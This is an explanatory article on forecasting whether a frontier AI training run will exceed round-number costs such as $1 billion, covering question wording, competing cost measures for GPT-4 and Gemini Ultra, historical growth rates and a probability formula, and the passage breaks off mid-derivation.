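# Forecasting whether an AI training run will cost more than a round-number sum

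## What a question about a training-cost threshold asks

A training-cost forecast estimates how likely it is that the cost of training one artificial intelligence (AI) model will pass a stated sum by a stated date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it predicts its data well. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the rise in the cost of the most expensive run to date, in 2023 dollars, from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026. Forecasters tend to ask about round sums such as $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion.

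The question *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute cost* is on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. It resolves to Yes if, on or before 31 December 2026, a leading AI developer discloses, or a reliable source reports, a single training run whose computing cost exceeds $1 billion. Nobody had traded on it by May 2026, so the probability shown then did not reflect a crowd's forecast. The wording is still a good place to begin because almost every term in it needs a definition.

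### The terms

A training run is the computation that produces one AI model. Unless stated otherwise, "training run" here means only the final run, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts. The Manifold market's rules similarly exclude the total cost of a research programme. Companies do not always separate the two in their accounts. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, took their spending on research computing directly from the listing documents and treated spending on final runs as a separate quantity.

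"Frontier model" can be defined relative to other models or by a fixed amount of training computation. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten that had used the most training computation when it was released. Epoch AI uses the same definition, under which the threshold rises as developers build larger models. Legislators have preferred a fixed threshold, usually 10²⁶ operations. A model of that size released in 2030 could legally count as a frontier model without being anywhere near the top ten. The difference hardly matters for the billion-dollar question, because a run that expensive would almost certainly produce a top-ten model.

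The operations are floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion of them. FLOP measure how much arithmetic a run took. Its cost also depends on the chips, the year and the contract, and on whether one counts the purchase of the hardware, the rent for it or the value it loses during the run.

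A forecasting question describes a possible future event and gives rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether it happened. People submit probabilities until the question closes, and someone later "resolves" it by declaring the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, then scores participants on how good their probabilities were.

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a reference class of comparable past cases. A training-cost question has more than one plausible reference class. One is past years, which show how often the record cost grew enough to reach a threshold of this kind. Another is past frontier models, which show how often anybody published a usable cost figure within, say, a year of release. The Manifold market depends on both the spending and the publication of a figure, so a forecaster who looks up only how fast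 costs have grown still lacks a base rate for publication.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if a question's criteria had been met, a test they credit to Phil Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. "Will AI training become ruinously expensive?" fails this test. "Will a training run cost more than $1 billion by the end of 2026?" also fails, because someone who could read every invoice at every company would still not know which costs to add up. Naming the cost measure would let the question pass the test, but would not make it answerable in practice, because the person who has to resolve it cannot read the invoices.

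### From spending to a Yes

For the Manifold market to end in Yes by the ordinary route, five things have to happen before the deadline.

1. A developer spends more than the threshold on one run.
2. The run finishes. Hardware trouble, poor results or a change of plan can end it early, and an abandoned run produces no model.
3. The developer releases the model. Manifold's wording does not strictly demand this, and a company could publish the cost of a model that it keeps to itself. But a release gives the developer an occasion to publish a technical report, and gives outsiders something to study.
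4. A cost figure appears, either from the developer or from researchers who work it out from the chips and the time used. The second route is harder than it sounds: Cottier and colleagues often could not determine how long a run had lasted, for lack of public information.
5. The resolver, meaning whoever has authority to settle the question, accepts the figure.

Write S, F, R, C and A for these events (spending, finishing, release, cost figure, acceptance), each by the deadline. The probability of a Yes by this route is then

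$$P(\text{Yes}) = P(S)\,P(F \mid S)\,P(R \mid S,F)\,P(C \mid S,F,R)\,P(A \mid S,F,R,C)$$

where each factor is the chance of one step given that the earlier ones have happened. If every factor were 0.9, a number chosen only for illustration, the product would be about 0.59. A forecaster can be quite sure of each step and still have real doubts about the whole.

The formula describes one run, but a run by any developer can resolve the question as yes, so a yes is more likely if several companies are spending at this level. The deadline makes a yes less likely because the cost figure, as well as the run, has to arrive in time. A run that ends in November 2026 may have no public cost figure until well into 2027.

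A cost figure can also come before the model exists. Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of the Indian developer Sarvam, said a planned model would cost $150 million to $200 million, according to Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar*. In October 2026 he had said that the company was still setting up the chips to train it. His figure also includes data and research. If a question had a $100 million threshold, its resolver would have to decide whether a budget counts as a cost, and how much of this one was for the training run.

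The last step can fail even when a large figure has been published. In August 2026 the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported, in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, that Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment company Cisco, had said training one frontier model now costs $3 billion to $5 billion. That is several times the Manifold threshold. But Patel named no model, Cisco did not develop any of the models in question, and the market's listed evidence consists of developers' own disclosures, calculations by Epoch AI and academic papers. A careful resolver would probably not accept the remark as evidence, although it may well be true.

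### Actual and recorded crossings

The Patel case shows why it helps to name two events separately. An *actual crossing* happens when a run costs more than the threshold, and it is complete once the developer has spent the money and the run has finished. A *recorded crossing* happens when a source that the question accepts reports that a run cost more than the threshold before the question is settled, so it also depends on all the later steps.

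The market's resolution may not match what developers spent. A developer may pass the threshold by spending $1.3 billion on a run but tell nobody. The market then resolves to No, and the forecasters who doubted the spending get good scores for a wrong belief. The market may also resolve to Yes when no developer passed the threshold, because an outside estimate was too high or used a broader measure of cost than the question's author intended.

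Whether a question asks about the true cost of a training run or a source's report of it depends partly on the platform. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has reviewers consider whether a question that names a source is meant to forecast that source or the "true answer". A question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic concerns the organization's behaviour, while a question about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA concerns the climate, and NASA supplies the measurement. Metaculus assumes the true answer unless the question's author stresses otherwise, so a question there about training cost "according to Epoch AI" would by default be about whether the cost actually crossed the threshold.

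Some questions are about the published record of training runs. One item in a Manifold list of predictions for 2026 is that Epoch AI will estimate that some run used more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anyone betting on it has to predict what Epoch will publish as well as what developers will train. The billion-dollar market is closer to this type, since it depends on what somebody discloses or reports.

Asking whether a crossing has been recorded makes the question easier to settle, which is a good reason to ask it that way, but the record may stop reflecting what people wanted to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of an organisation that changes its methods, leadership or focus before the question resolves. *Best practices for question writing* describes a related problem, "trivial pathways", where an unrelated cause drives most of the uncertainty in the answer.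 One of its examples is a question about how fast the largest training experiments would grow, which a forecaster could answer by looking at how often anyone ran big experiments, without studying what drove the trend. Similarly, the answer to a question about training costs can depend mostly on whether a company discloses them, which is useful for studying corporate secrecy but unhelpful to someone who wants to know about spending.

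### Why the thresholds are round

Round cost thresholds such as $1 billion are popular because they are easy to state, though nothing in particular happens to an AI model when its cost passes one. Legislators have liked them for much the same reason. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's legislature used the same two numbers in its RAISE Act the following year. According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the Act as passed applied to developers that had trained at least one such model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models.

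Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced the law's test based on computing costs with one based on annual revenue above $500 million, to match a later California law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, as defining a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations, with no mention of cost. The new thresholds are also round numbers, but a company's revenue is already in its accounts, whereas the cost of a single training run depends on what one chooses to include.

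Another reason to choose a particular round number is that a forecasting question is worth asking only if its answer is in doubt. *Best practices for question writing* uses the term "failed parameter tuning" for thresholds that leave no doubt, as in a question about whether the world will invest less than $100 trillion in AI research in a year. The natural choice is therefore the next round number above the current record. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) set its threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, to be reached before June 2027. That was about twice the largest known run at the time, for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Likewise, when the record cost is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, the natural threshold is $1 billion.

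If question writers move up in powers of ten, the next threshold is never more than ten times the record. Where records rise quickly, a crossing within a few years is then plausible but uncertain. A high share of Yes answers among past questions would therefore reflect how far ahead the writers chose to look, as well as how fast costs grew. When the threshold is close to the record, the choice of cost measure can decide the outcome. Cottier and colleagues found that costs at cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as costs based on the hardware's loss of value, and the threshold in the RAND question was twice the record.

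Some authors take their number from a prediction instead. Manifold's *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?* tests Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* that the largest training clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars around 2028. The $100 billion threshold is far above any recorded training cost, and it applies to the depreciated value of the computers and buildings, not the cost of a run.

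### Who uses the forecasts

Regulators need to know how many models a threshold will cover, and when. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold that covers one developer at first can cover much of the industry a few years later. To account for this, the drafters of *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year. However, under the version described in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts. The drafters therefore had to forecast for themselves how long $100 million would keep smaller developers outside the law. The relevant event for such a forecast is the actual crossing of the threshold,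 because a developer knows its own costs and has legal duties whether or not the public has seen a figure.

Investors want to know whether the spending will pay. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes a presentation, presumably meant for current and potential investors, in which OpenAI planned to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. A total like that covers both training models and serving customers. Spending on a single model carries its own risk. Patel went on to claim that a frontier model must earn $20 billion to $30 billion to repay its cost and that a newer one replaces it within months. Cox (2026), in *AI IPOs 101*, a report for Deutsche Bank, notes that private model makers disclose little about their business and expects stock-market listings to change this. Investors also help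 determine whether a run crosses the threshold. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of their study, Cottier and colleagues warned that developers would struggle to raise enough capital to stay on trend unless investors believed in the returns.

People who forecast AI progress use spending as a clue to what future models will be able to do. More money buys more computation, which lets developers train larger models on more data, and researchers have found that models improve in a fairly regular way as both increase. But the links from money to computation and from computation to capability are loose, because a dollar buys more computation as chips improve, and better methods get more out of the same computation. A billion-dollar run in 2030 should therefore produce a much stronger model than a billion-dollar run in 2026, so a cost forecast is little guide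 to capability without a forecast of what the money will buy.

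## How a training cost is calculated, and why one run has several costs

Four figures circulate as the "training cost" of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023: $40 million, $79 million, over $140 million, and $800 million. Each measures something different, so a forecaster asked whether GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train could defend either answer. Cottier and colleagues explain the methods behind all four.

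### Chip-hours

Every measure except the purchase price starts from chip-hours. One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000. When a developer does not publish the number, researchers can work it out from the amount of arithmetic in the run:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600}$$

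Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Chips fall short of their top speed because they lose time to memory bottlenecks and network delays.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). If OpenAI used Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the formula gives between 37 million and 62 million chip-hours. This range is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's FLOP figure rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, and converting it back into chip-hours mostly recovers those inputs.

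### Amortized cost

Amortizing a purchase means spreading its cost over its working life. A developer that buys chips still has them when the run ends, so Cottier and colleagues charge the run only for the value the chips lose during it. In their model, chips lose value because newer ones do more work per dollar. They left out breakdowns because the manufacturer covers defects under warranty and the effect looked small.

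The calculation begins with the price of a chip installed and connected. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. An eight-chip server costs 1.66 times as much as eight loose chips. Equipment that links the servers makes up about 19% of the cost of the whole cluster, so the server price is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.19), or about 1.23, to add a 23% networking overhead. An installed A100 therefore cost about $30,600, roughly twice the price of the chip.

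The next step is to find what the chip was worth when training began:

$$\text{start value per chip} = \frac{\text{acquisition cost per chip}}{\exp(t \cdot r \ln 10)}$$

Here *t* is the time in years between the hardware becoming available and the start of the run, and *r* is the rate of depreciation, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 10^0.14 is about 1.38, so a dollar buys 38% more performance each year. A year-old chip is worth 1/1.38, or 72%, of its original price. The factor ln 10, about 2.303, converts powers of ten into the powers of *e* used in the formula.

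Last comes the value lost during the run:

$$\text{amortized hardware cost} \approx \text{start value per chip} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{365 \times 24} \times r \ln 10$$

The fraction converts chip-hours to chip-years, and *r* ln 10 is about 0.32, so each chip-year uses up about 32% of a chip's starting value. This is a straight-line approximation to a curve. The exact loss over a year-long run would be 28%, but most runs are far shorter, and for those the difference is negligible. The approximation is useful because researchers can often estimate chip-hours without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run.

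Energy is a separate term:

$$\text{energy cost} = \text{price per kWh} \times \text{rated power} \times \text{share drawn} \times \text{PUE} \times \text{chip-hours}$$

Rated power is in kilowatts and includes the chip's share of its server's power. GPUs draw about 75% of their rated power on average during training. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, accounts for the electricity used for cooling and power distribution, which adds about 10% at the largest cloud companies. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, so if electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each chip-hour costs about 8 cents. Energy averaged 9% of amortized cost across the models in the study.

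With a few assumptions, these formulas come close to the published $40 million for GPT-4. The A100 went on sale in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If the run took three months, it began about 1.75 years after the chips could have been delivered, when they were worth 57% of their purchase price. The hardware had cost $800 million, so its value was then about $455 million. The run used up 8% of that value, or about $37 million, and energy brings the total to roughly $40 million.

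The result depends on *r*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. With a higher *r*, old chips are worth less at the start of a run but lose a larger share of that value during it, and the two effects partly cancel. Cottier and colleagues found that costs rose by an average of 10% with *r* at 0.18 and by 30% with an extreme value of 0.3. If a developer starts training as soon as its chips arrive, only the second effect applies, and raising *r* from 0.14 to 0.17 increases the hardware cost by about a fifth.

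### Cloud-price cost

The cloud-price method is much shorter:

$$\text{cloud-price cost} = \text{price per chip-hour} \times \text{chip-hours}$$

Cottier and colleagues looked up the rental price of the right chip, at about the right date, from the cloud company that each model's developer most likely used (Microsoft in OpenAI's case). By default, they used the price for a three-year commitment. List prices for shorter rentals are higher, but the quotes they requested showed that large customers can negotiate.

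Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey, uses this method with Epoch's data and estimates that GPT-4 cost $79 million to train. The 2024 edition's estimate was $78 million, according to Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024). The estimate for the original 2017 Transformer, whose design most language models still follow, changed proportionally more between editions, from about $900 to about $670.

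The gap between $40 million and $79 million comes entirely from the price of a chip-hour. At $30,600 per installed chip, $800 million buys about 26,000 A100s. Running them all for three months uses about 57 million chip-hours, which is within the range calculated above. On these assumptions, the cost per chip-hour comes to about 70 cents under the amortized method and about $1.40 under the cloud method.

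The rent a cloud company charges has to cover its buildings, staff, maintenance, borrowing and idle machines, and leave a profit. A developer that owns its chips does not pay that profit, and one with a private contract may pay less of it, so Cottier and colleagues expect cloud prices to overstate what most frontier developers spend. The amortized figure leaves out buildings, maintenance and borrowing, which an owner still has to pay for, so an owner's real cost probably lies between the two figures. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized figure wherever the data allow it.

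### Acquisition and development cost

Acquisition cost is the installed price per chip multiplied by the number of chips. For GPT-4 it is $800 million, twenty times the amortized cost. The amortized cost is lower mostly because it includes only three months of depreciation instead of the whole purchase, and partly because of the chips' age when training began. The same cluster can later train other models, so adding up acquisition costs across models would count some chips more than once. Acquisition cost is still the right figure for judging who can afford to enter the field, since a company must have or borrow the money before its first run starts.

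Development cost covers the work around the final run as well. Cottier and colleagues multiply the computation of the final run by a factor that they put between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, to allow for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The evidence for this factor is thin and comes mostly from older models:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, took computation equal to 14% of the main run. That sets a minimum, since it leaves out failures and other experiments.
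- The team behind BLOOM, an openly documented model from an international research project, spent about 63% of its computation on smaller models, which implies a factor of about 2.7.
- The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- One estimate for Meta's AI computing as a whole gives one part experiments to two parts training, or a factor of 1.5.

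Staff are an additional cost. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named on each model's paper, assumed that most had worked on it only part of the time (a median of 20% for GPT-4), and multiplied their time by a median compensation of $330,000 a year, including company shares. Across the four models studied this way, staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost. Excluding shares lowers this to between 19% and 33%, so whether a run close to the threshold exceeds it can depend on whether shares count as spending.

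Hardware for GPT-4 cost $90 million over its entire development. Across the four models, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total development cost, which puts GPT-4's total between about $140 million and $190 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indicated that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, according to Stanford HAI. His figure fits the development estimate well and both estimates for the final run poorly, but the error ranges are too wide to tell which costs he was counting.

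The same confusion occurs in reverse with DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with a reported cost of about $6 million. Stanford HAI mentions reports disputing the figure because salaries, research and hardware purchases would make the total far higher. But that total is different from the cost of the final run, which can be $6 million even if the company spent many times as much on the work leading up to it.

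### Gemini Ultra

Google DeepMind released Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. The 2025 AI Index lists its cloud-price cost as $192 million, about 2.4 times that of GPT-4, and Epoch estimates that training Gemini took about 2.4 times as much computation. But its amortized cost is $30 million, less than GPT-4's.

The reversal comes from the chips. Google trained Gemini on its own tensor processing units, or TPUs, which it rents out but does not sell, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high estimate instead. The low estimate, about $2,200 for the TPU v4, scales down the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia chip and leaves out what Google spends on design. The high estimate, about $12,100, is what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for, including the seller's markup. They then took the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, which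 is about $5,200. Their estimates for other TPU versions were also close to $5,000.

Using the high estimate instead would raise Gemini's amortized cost to about $70 million, which is above GPT-4's but still well below $192 million. The remaining gap is the difference between what a TPU costs Google and what Google charges its customers. There is still a case for the larger number. If Google could have rented those chips out at the price it charges customers, it gave up roughly $192 million in revenue by using them itself, though that sum would not appear in its accounts as a payment.

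Gemini's development cost can be estimated at about $130 million. Multiplying $30 million by the median factor of 2.2 gives $66 million for computing, and staff made up the other 49% of the total. The staff share may be too high, because Gemini's paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom probably did very little, compared with 284 for GPT-4. The acquisition cost can only be given as a very broad range, because the study found that buying the hardware generally costs ten to a hundred times the amortized figure.

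| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | Value that the hardware loses in the final run, plus energy | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours of the final run at rental prices | $79 million | $192 million |
| Development cost | Computing for the final run and experiments, plus research staff | about $140–190 million | about $130 million |
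| Acquisition cost | Purchase of all the hardware used | $800 million | $300 million to $3 billion |

### Which dollars, and which run

Even with the measure fixed, whether a cost exceeds a threshold can depend on the year of the dollars. Epoch states its amortized costs in 2023 dollars. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024), which republishes the series, says the adjustment uses the US Consumer Price Index. Forecasting questions usually give a plain dollar amount, which most readers would take to mean dollars unadjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, a run that costs exactly $1 billion in 2028 will appear in 2023 dollars as about $860 million. At recent rates, training costs grow by that much in only a couple of months, but the difference can still change a question's answer. Our World in Data also describes the series as the cost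 of "developing" a system, although it covers only hardware and energy for training, so a resolver in a hurry could easily mistake it for development cost.

Deciding where a run begins and ends is harder. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then put it through further stages, often including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's database counts all these stages in a model's training time. If a developer starts from a model it has already published, however, the database counts the earlier model's training toward the new model's training computation but not toward its training time. If a company spends $700 million on a base model and a year later spends $400 million on reinforcement learning to make a new model from it, the new model cost either $400 million or $1.1 billion. Anyone writing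 a question with a $1 billion threshold needs to specify which figure counts.

Synthetic data raises a similar difficulty, because developers increasingly train on text that other models have written, and generating that text takes chips. Cottier and colleagues leave out the cost of acquiring data, and Epoch's definitions of training time and computation do not mention the chips used to generate synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own practice attempts during training, so the computation for them would normally count as part of the run. A company could therefore change the cost of its "training run" by moving much the same work into or out of training, without changing its total spending.

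Failed attempts count toward development cost, not the cost of the final run, but the distinction is less clear when a run breaks down halfway and engineers restart it from a saved copy. An estimate that multiplies the number of chips by elapsed time will include the wasted hours, while one based on the arithmetic needed to train the finished model may miss them.

A question that mentions a "frontier" model also needs to define the term, because Epoch's current database applies it only to the top five models by training computation, not the top ten.

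### How far off the estimates may be

Cottier and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in their inputs and give 90% intervals as multiples of the central estimate. Acquisition costs could be 0.5 to 2 times the stated figure for GPUs and 0.2 to 4 times for TPUs. Amortized costs are less certain, at 0.3 to 4 times for GPUs and 0.2 to 5 times for TPUs. That puts GPT-4's amortized cost between $12 million and $160 million, and Gemini Ultra's between $6 million and $150 million. Both ranges extend above $100 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours. The study gives no such interval for costs based on cloud prices.

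Epoch also grades the entries in its database by confidence. A "confident" value should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within 10 and a "speculative" one to within 31. Epoch gives its estimate of GPT-4's computation as an example of a speculative value. That range is far wider than the interval on GPT-4's cost, which allows for an error of about a factor of 3 in the chip-hours. The grade is probably best read as a broad label for estimates built on secondhand reports, but it is still a reason not to treat the cost interval as the outer limit.

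Checks against real spending are scarce. Cottier and colleagues found only two models for which the developers had independently reported both the computing used and the cost:

- For BLOOM, the project's budget and energy records imply about $1.2 million for the final run. The amortized estimate was somewhat under $1 million and the cloud estimate about $2 million.
- For OPT-175B, Meta's logbook shows 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate was 25% too low and the amortized one 65% too low.

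All four estimates were within a factor of three, which is encouraging. But both runs cost several hundred times less than $1 billion, and both teams had published the details needed for such estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even how long they trained several of their largest models.

### The gap between measures, in months of growth

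Several later models have a wider gap between cloud-price and amortized cost than the twofold average in the 2024 study. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, cost $170 million at cloud prices according to Stanford HAI and $50 million on Epoch's amortized measure, a ratio of 3.4. For xAI's Grok-2, released a month later, the figures are $107 million and $30 million. Both models cost more than $100 million at cloud prices but $50 million or less on the amortized measure.

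Cottier and colleagues estimate that amortized cost grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and Epoch's more recent estimate for training costs is a factor of 3.5. The table puts these ratios in context by showing how long growth at each rate would take to close each gap.

| Gap | Ratio | Months at 2.4× a year | Months at 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-price over amortized, 2024 average | 2 | 10 | 7 |
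| Cloud-price over amortized, Llama 3.1-405B | 3.4 | 17 | 12 |
| Cloud-price over amortized, Gemini Ultra | 6.4 | 25 | 18 |
| Development over amortized, GPT-4 | 3.5 to 4.8 | 17 to 21 | 12 to 15 |
| Acquisition over amortized, GPT-4 | 20 | 41 | 29 |

The choice of measure can therefore move the date of a crossing by seven months to more than three years of growth in spending. For example, Gemini Ultra was the first model with a published estimate to pass $100 million at cloud prices, in December 2023. On Epoch's amortized figures, no model passed that sum until xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, nineteen months later.

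## Extrapolating past growth and turning it into a probability

The simplest way to forecast a training cost is to estimate how fast costs have grown and assume they will keep growing at the same rate, which gives a projected cost for any date. Turning the projection into a probability also requires estimating how wrong it could be. Costs in this section are amortized costs of the final run, in 2023 dollars, unless stated otherwise.

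### The growth rate

Cottier and colleagues began with 276 notable models published between October 2015 and December 2023. They kept the 41 frontier models and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their costs:

$$\log_{10} C = a + g\,t$$

Here *C* is the cost, *t* is the publication date in years, and *g* is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by a constant factor. The slope was 0.38, so costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months.

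The fit has an R-squared of 0.58, so the line accounts for 58% of the variation in log cost among the 41 models. The remaining scatter is large. For example, Epoch AI's cost table lists GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's PaLM 2 at $5 million, with dates two months apart in 2023.

Much of the scatter comes from Google's models. Excluding those trained on Google's own chips leaves 22 models and raises R-squared to 0.77 and the growth rate to about 3 times a year. It isn't obvious which rate to prefer, because the costs of Google's models depend on a rough guess about what a chip costs the company, but a trend without Google leaves out one of the biggest developers. The choice of cost measure can change the level of a cost by a factor of twenty but hardly affects the growth rate, which was 2.5 times a year using either cloud rental prices or hardware purchase prices. Counting the top three, five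 or twenty models instead of the top ten gave similar results.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the date of the first $1 billion run by starting from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and multiplying by 2.4 for each year. This gives about $1 billion at the start of 2027.

An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), shows how much a growth rate can depend on the choice of models. Across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, it found that training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1 times. But for 25 "large-scale" systems, which had used unusually large amounts of computation for their time, the rate was only 0.2, or 1.6 times. Much of the difference came from a few expensive early outliers, such as DeepMind's Go-playing programs of 2017, which raised the start of the trend line and so flattened it. Extending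 the flatter line gave a cost of about $80 million for a large-scale system at the beginning of 2030. GPT-4, which OpenAI published six weeks after the study appeared, cost half that amount by Epoch's later figures.

The study's own best guess, which followed neither line, was that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. It assumed that the cost would then grow by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. These numbers imply a $1 billion run in about 2027, close to the date that Cottier and colleagues reached from a lower starting point and a faster growth rate.

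The newest figure, which Epoch AI gave in November 2026, is higher, with training costs growing by 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI gave no interval and did not explain the calculation. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown by 5 times a year since 2020. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation every year, the cost grows by 5/1.49, or about 3.4 times a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in computation is 4 to 6, which gives 2.7 to 4.0 for cost. The starting date probably explains much of the difference from 2.4, because a trend that begins in 2020 and covers only language models leaves out the expensive game-playing systems of the 2010s.

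| Estimate | Models | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023, all systems | 124, from 2009 to 2022 | 3.1× | 2.3× to 3.6× |
| Epoch AI, 2023, large-scale systems | 25, from 2015 to 2022 | 1.6× | 1.3× to 2.5× |
| Cottier and colleagues | 41, from 2015 to 2023 | 2.4× | 2.0× to 2.9× |
| Cottier and colleagues, without Google's chips | 22, same period | 3.0× | 2.4× to 3.7× |
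| Epoch AI, 2026 | not stated | 3.5× | none given |

### The series of records

A threshold question depends on the most expensive run so far. In Epoch AI's table, six runs have set a new cost record since GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system.

| Model | Developer | Released | Cost | Multiple of previous record | Months since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Google | September 2016 | $0.2 million | – | – |
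| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | October 2017 | $0.6 million | 3 | 13 |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI | December 2019 | $4 million | 6.7 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022 | $5 million | 1.25 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | $40 million | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | $50 million | 1.25 | 16 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | $500 million | 10 | 12 |

From GNMT to Grok 4, the record cost grew by a factor of 2,500 in 8.8 years, or 2.4 times a year. This matches the regression partly by luck, because the result depends heavily on whether the period ends just before or just after a large increase. Three of the six increases account for four-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation would have given 1.9 times a year on the day before xAI released Grok 4, and it gave 2.2 by early December 2026, with no new record in the table.

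Some steps may look bigger than they were because the table has no cost for several large models, including xAI's Grok-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which both came before Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4.5 slightly below Grok 4's. The record therefore probably rose from $50 million to $500 million in at least two steps, and passed $100 million several months before Grok 4.

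The same gaps make it hard to interpret the period since then. Poleg's chart, which runs to July 2026, still shows the record at about ten times the cost of GPT-4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Perhaps nobody trained anything more expensive in that time, or perhaps somebody did and outsiders could not estimate the cost.

### A formula for the probability

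Suppose that a record run cost *C*₀, that the deadline is *T* years later, and that log cost grows by *g* a year. The central projection for the log of the record at the deadline is

$$m = \log_{10} C_0 + gT$$

A projection can miss in at least three ways. The starting cost is itself an estimate, the growth rate may be wrong, and the next large run may come early or late. If these errors are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) on the logarithmic scale, their variances add up:

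$$s^2 = \sigma_L^2 + (T\sigma_g)^2 + (g\sigma_\tau)^2$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the starting level. The second is the uncertainty in the growth rate, multiplied by *T* because a mistake about the rate compounds every year. The third converts a timing error into a cost error: if the next large run comes a year late, the record at the deadline is a year's growth lower than it would have been. The probability that the record exceeds a threshold *K* is then

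$$P(\text{actual crossing}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \log_{10} K}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(0) is 0.5, so a projection that lands exactly on the threshold gives an even chance. A projection one standard deviation above the threshold gives 84%.

The three spreads need values, and only the first comes directly from a published interval.

- **Starting level, 0.34.** The 90% interval that Cottier and colleagues give for models trained on ordinary graphics chips runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. That is 1.12 orders of magnitude from end to end, and a 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations.
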